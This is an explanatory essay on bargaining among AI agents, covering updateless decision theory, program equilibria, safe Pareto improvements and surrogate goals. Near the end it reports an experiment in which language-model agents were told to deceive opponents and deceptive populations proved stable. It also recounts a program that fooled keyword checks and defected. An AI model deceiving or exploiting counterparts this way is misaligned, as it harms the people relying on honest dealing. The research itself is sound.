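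Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. The agent pays after the coin lands heads, and a week later the same person asks again, citing the same toss. By the agent's original beliefs, paying is as good a policy as before. At $100 a week, it would pay $5,200 in a year because of a coin it has known all along landed heads. Something similar happens, on a smaller scale, to an agent that refuses the same fixed player every week.

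LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a page Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. That would cover more than new possibilities. But the agent still needs to know which changes to allow, which is much the same problem as choosing *f*.

### Making clashes less costly

Some recent work tries to limit the damage when policies clash, whatever the agents' reasons for choosing them. The pie rule from April 2025, described earlier, keeps the loss small when two blind claims overlap slightly, but both players have to use it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) proposes a more general approach, in which players change their bargaining strategies in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. They might agree on a less destructive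 form of conflict but commit to bargain as if conflict were still as destructive as before.

Suppose two players clash in one meeting out of ten, and each loses 100 points per clash, for an average loss of 10 points per meeting. If they replace the clash with one in which each loses 10 points, but keep making the same demands, the average loss falls to 1. If the smaller penalty made them so bold that they clashed every time, the average loss would return to 10. They therefore have to keep bargaining as though a clash still meant losing 100 points. Doing so also answers Clippy's worry that a softer penalty would make Friendly demand more, provided Clippy can verify that Friendly's demand hasn't changed.

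The agents with different definitions of bullying could both accept such an arrangement, because it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. Neither would lose bargaining power, and they could still disagree about who should get the extra $1.25. But their commitments would have to allow it, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule it out.

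## Agents that read each other's programs

An agent that commits early does so before learning the other player's policy, because learning it first could force the agent to yield. A program game avoids this problem by having both players submit computer programs at the same time. Each program receives the other's text before choosing a move, so each policy can respond to the other without either player going first.

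*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds managed by AI systems whose code is public. Each fund has $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both clean up their towns, each gets 30,000 units, and if both fight global warming, each gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans up its town while the other fights global warming gets 50,000, so neither gives to fight global warming unconditionally. A program can instead give on the condition that the other program does too.

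A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

### Copies, proofs and simulations

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. When both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits it and the other submits anything else, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1. Other researchers had found the same program earlier, starting in 1984.

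The program works only if both players write exactly the same text. Oesterheld told Filan in a February 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would break it. Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on a text. But in the demand game the text would have to specify the split, so by agreeing on it they would already have settled the bargain.

Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled a tournament around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's text. He thought the winning program had contained those words and defected anyway.

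In 2014 Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, described programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, which seems circular. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain that a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

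1. If P were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true.
2. The formal system can prove step 1, because it follows from how the programs work.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't need to have the same text. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. But proofs can be hard to find. Lin and colleagues note that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do, and FairBot defects whenever its search for a proof fails.

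Oesterheld's 2019 program, ϵGroundedFairBot, runs the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 1 per cent chance, which ends the chain of simulations after 100 levels on average. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up the chain, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects against it gets 4 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating.

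### A program for the demand game

An agent could adapt Oesterheld's idea to the demand game by submitting this program.

1. With a probability of 1 per cent, write 5 and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and call the number it writes *m*.
3. If *m* is 5 or less, write 10 − *m*. If *m* is higher, write 5.

This case is close to flat refusal, but with a simulation instead of foresight. One conditional opponent, the prober, runs the agent's program against a program that always writes 9. If the agent's program replies with 1, the prober writes 9 too, because it concludes that the agent yields. Otherwise the prober writes 5.

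| Other program | *m* in the agent's simulation | Agent writes | Other program writes | Payoffs, agent's first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0, 0 |
| Prober | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5 |
| Copy of the agent's program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5 |
| Always writes 3 | 3 | 7, or 5 one time in 100 | 3 | 6.98, 3 |

The agent sees that the rigid program writes 9 and writes 5 itself, so both get nothing. The prober tests the agent's program, finds that it writes 5 against a 9, and settles for 5. When the agent's program meets a copy of itself, the simulation at the bottom of the chain writes 5, and each program above it replies with 10 − 5, which is also 5.

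If the agent had submitted a program that always gives a best response, the prober's test would have produced a 1, and the prober would have taken $9. Two such programs playing each other would also never finish, because each would have to run the other first.

The agent's program never writes less than 5, so no opponent can get more than $5 from it. Two copies of it are therefore in equilibrium. But a program that writes 5 without reading anything would get the same results in the first three rows of the table. Reading helps against the timid program in the last row, but it can also backfire.

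Suppose the other player submits a more accommodating version, which writes 4 in step 1 and accepts demands of up to 6. If the chain of simulations ends with a 5, both programs write 5 at every level above it. If it ends with a 4, the agent writes 6 and the other program writes 4. Each program runs its own simulation, and about half of these end with a 5 and half with a 4. In about a quarter of games, the agent therefore writes 6 while the other program writes 5, and both get nothing. The agent averages about $4, although it could have had $5 every time by always writing 5.

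Researchers want programs to avoid failures like this one. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that a slight, harmless difference in how the other program cooperates shouldn't ruin the outcome, but that researchers usually leave this kind of robustness informal. For example, it is unclear how much a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 per cent more often. He thought his paper with Cooper and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), made some progress by defining a class of simulating programs, with each definition building on simpler ones.

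Reading also lets the agent test directly whether an opponent is rigid, by running the opponent's program against a yielding policy, a refusing policy and as many others as time allows. A program that always writes 9 will write 9 in every test, while the prober will write 9 against the yielding policy and 5 against the refusing one. The agent could then accept $1 from the rigid program and insist on $5 from the prober, like the earlier agent that could identify each player's type.

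However, the agent can see from a program's text that it always writes 9, but not why somebody submitted it. If players know that the agent yields to such programs, anyone who would have submitted the prober can instead submit one that always writes 9. The agent therefore still needs flat or graduated refusal.

### Almost any split can be stable

The agent's program insists on 5, but its designer could have chosen another number. A program that insists on *k* writes *k* in step 1, accepts demands of up to 10 − *k*, and writes *k* if the other program demands more. It never writes less than *k*, so its opponent can't get more than 10 − *k*. Any two such programs are therefore in equilibrium if their numbers add up to 10, as when one insists on 7 and the other on 3.

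This is a folk theorem, a type of result that game theorists first developed for repeated games. In those games, almost any outcome can be stable as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if everyone else tried to hurt it. Lin and colleagues note that program games allow the same range of outcomes in a single round, because a program can punish an opponent based on the opponent's code.

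In the demand game, a player can limit the other to $0 by writing 10, so even a wasteful outcome such as 4 and 3 can be stable. Each program writes its number, 4 or 3, if it recognises the expected partner, and 10 if it doesn't. In Chicken, a driver can limit the other to −1 by going straight, so any outcome that gives both drivers at least −1 can be stable.

Reading each other's programs therefore doesn't settle which split the players should aim for. If a program that insists on 7 meets one that insists on 5, both get nothing, although each would have made a deal with some other partner.

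*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how sensible players might submit such programs. In its example, two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Each person thinks the other's program probably asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that unconditionally insists on another. The best reply is a program that unconditionally insists on one's own favourite, so both people submit one and the meeting never happens. Each has reasoned like the human who writes 9, but here both sides do it at once.

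### When it helps to be able to simulate

In some situations only one side can examine the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's move and then choose a best response.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system invest it. If the company is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it isn't, it takes $150,000 and she loses her savings. Alice expects to be cheated, so she doesn't invest, and neither side gains anything. Now suppose she can spend $7,000 to test what the company's program will do.

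If the company were always honest, Alice would save herself the cost of the test, and the company could then cheat her. In the new equilibrium, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. The test therefore saves Alice 7 per cent of $100,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs, so she is indifferent between testing and trusting blindly. She tests five times in six. The company then gets $150,000 one time in six by cheating, an average of $25,000, which is also what it gets by being honest. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. (The old equilibrium, in which she walks away, still exists too.)

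A cheaper test wouldn't make Alice use it more often. If it cost $3,000, she would still test five times in six, but the company would cheat only 3 per cent of the time.

In another of their games, the ability to simulate harms the player who has it. The row player's payoffs come first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better by choosing Left whatever the row player does, so the row player replies with Down and gets 2. But if the row player always simulates first, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with Up. The row player then becomes a follower, like the agent that foresees a 9, and gets 1 while the column player gets 2.

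Kovařík and colleagues also prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. In some other games simulation harms both players, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep its choice private. In others, the best outcome for both requires simulation to be neither free nor too expensive. If there are two incompatible ways to cooperate, each can have its own equilibrium with simulation, so the players still have to choose between them.

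These results assume that the simulator always gives a best response to what it finds. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely the results apply. An agent with a policy of refusing to be exploited doesn't fit the assumption.

### Replacing the outcome of a clash

The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposal for less damaging clashes is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who have delegates play a game for them and don't know how likely the delegates are to make each choice. In their formal version, the players change the payoffs they instruct the delegates to maximise.

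DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, giving each party the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war. Neither side has to reduce its claim, and both avoid the fighting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues then consider players who do have beliefs about each other, possibly wrong ones, and who submit the program they think is best. Each player starts with a default program, such as the one that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, and puts it inside a program that can renegotiate.

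1. The program reads the other one. If the other program can't renegotiate, it uses its default program.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It compares the outcomes that the two programs propose as a replacement, each of which must be at least as good for both players.
4. If the proposals are the same, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise, it does what its default program would have done.

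In the scheduling game, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever the default programs choose different slots. Each person then gets 1 instead of nothing. If the default programs agree on a slot, nothing changes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players have no reason to avoid renegotiation if they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. Not punishing them roughly means that a program that doesn't reach a new deal with them treats them just as it would have treated their default program. But the programs must propose the same replacement, and players may also disagree about which one. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this problem and called it the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements.

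### The least that each player can secure

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program list several outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If any outcomes are on both lists, a fixed rule chooses one of them. The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because a player can get the same results under a different rule by changing its list.

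A program's list can also depend on the other program. Suppose the first person in the scheduling game always lists slot 3 as a fallback. This helps if the second person would accept nothing else on the first person's list. But if the second person would have accepted something better for the first, the rule might now choose slot 3 instead. The first person's program can avoid this by listing slot 3 only when the second person would accept nothing better for the first.

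An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, players are willing to renegotiate until each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, which pay each person at least 1. So each person can secure at least 1, no matter how aggressive their default programs are.

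Suppose a clash would leave one player with less than this minimum. The other player can add fallback outcomes to its own list that raise the first player to its minimum and no higher. Every efficient deal gives the first player at least that much, so it gains nothing by holding out for the fallbacks, and adding them should not make it bargain harder. If both players add such fallbacks, their lists overlap at a point where each gets at least its minimum.

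The theorem depends on these conditions.

- Each player is certain that a program that never renegotiates will respond to its program in the same way as to its default program.
- Each player is certain that adding these fallbacks to its list won't make the other player remove anything from theirs. The other player may respond only by accepting some of the fallbacks.
- If the two lists gain new outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one chosen before, the rule never makes a choice that is worse for either of them.
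- The available actions are continuous, so that the fallback exists. Players can usually arrange this by using shared lotteries.

The players must also prefer the longer list when they expect both lists to do equally well, because the theorem shows only that adding the fallbacks never lowers a player's expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that both players take part in the program game, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit only programs that finish running.

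In Chicken, the lowest payoff a driver gets in any efficient outcome is −1, for swerving while the other goes straight. If both drivers' default programs go straight, renegotiation gives each at least −1 instead of −100. A shared lottery in which both swerve 99 times out of 100 and crash once would give each exactly −1 on average. Programs that accept only this minimum would therefore still crash occasionally, but a clash would leave each driver no worse off on average than giving way.

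In the demand game, the lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is $0, which a player gets when the other takes all $10. A clash also pays $0, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than a clash. If the rules allowed only numbers from 1 to 9, the lowest efficient payoff would be $1, and two programs that wrote 9 could secure $1 each instead of $0. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how much worse a clash is than the most lopsided deal.

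Players can agree on something better than the minimum. For example, two programs for the demand game could both list 4 and 4 as a fallback. But DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players won't always have an incentive to go beyond the minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

### Do cheaper clashes lead to higher demands?

The objection that a softer penalty encourages people to demand more applies clearly to Chicken. Once renegotiation has reduced the penalty for a crash to 1 point, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −1 if the other doesn't. A driver who swerves gets 0 if the other swerves and −1 if the other doesn't. Going straight is never worse and sometimes better, so both drivers might as well go straight, and each then gets −1.

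The arrangement can therefore leave drivers worse off. Without it, in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, they crash about once in 430 meetings and average −0.05. If they kept the same probabilities and each crash were replaced with an outcome worth −1, they would average 0.18. But if they always went straight because crashes had become less harmful, they would average −1.

The reply is that a player should agree to renegotiate only if the other side's demands don't rise as a result. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni considers two ways to make this condition precise. One is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the arrangement. The other side then loses no bargaining power by taking part. In a program game, the other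 side can check this by running the agent's default program against a version of its own program that doesn't renegotiate.

An agent can still get around this condition. A driver who expects nearly everyone to renegotiate might go straight against everybody. That driver treats participants and non-participants alike, but wouldn't have been so bold if a crash still meant losing 100.

This bolder policy is risky if some drivers refuse to renegotiate. Suppose the other drivers go straight half the time. Going straight instead of swerving gains 5 points against a driver who swerves, and loses 99 against one who goes straight and refuses to renegotiate. The bolder policy therefore scores higher on average only if fewer than about 5 per cent of drivers refuse, so it remains tempting where nearly everyone renegotiates.

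DiGiovanni's other condition, foreknowledge independence, rules it out. It requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. The driver would have to choose as though a crash still meant losing 100. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider this condition important, but that the precise argument for it is less clear. It is an open question whether players need the condition.

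The 2024 theorem also needs more work. DiGiovanni argues that players won't punish an agent for offering the fallback, because the agent can offer it on condition that the other side doesn't bargain harder. A player who bargained harder would lose the fallback that made doing so attractive. But the published algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation, and DiGiovanni says it should be changed. The argument also assumes that players base their demands on detailed information about each other, but they might use something much cruder, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all.

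The theorem also assumes that the players commit independently. In a race to commit, however, each may try to influence the other by announcing its commitment first. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but that this requires a more careful check.

A different kind of safe Pareto improvement may avoid the need to check what the other side would have done. An agent could design its successor to care slightly more about a new goal than about the original one. This surrogate goal is meant to draw threats away from what the agent itself values, without changing how much the successor concedes. For example, a threatener might destroy something that matters only to the successor, harming nobody else. Others might simply be able to verify that the successor has the new goal. But surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them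 before making any other bargaining commitments.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have begun to test whether AI models make commitments that would unwisely rule out such arrangements, according to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). They are also working on the theory and on a benchmark for how well models reason about it, but they describe their capacity for this work as very limited.

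### Whether players will have programs to read

Oesterheld told Filan that program games could be a quite literal model of how AI systems from different organisations might interact. One side could publish its code and let the other side run it. If it kept the code secret, none of these equilibria would be available. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Even when an AI system's designers reveal everything, another agent can't easily interpret the millions of numbers that make up a neural network. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that language models write an agent's policy as ordinary code, which other language models can read.

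*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models do this. Models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models may well read code better. In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first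 round, then relied more on its past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population would evolve. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, but in a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. Neither game required the agents to divide a fixed sum, so the experiments don't show whether the agents would avoid incompatible demands.
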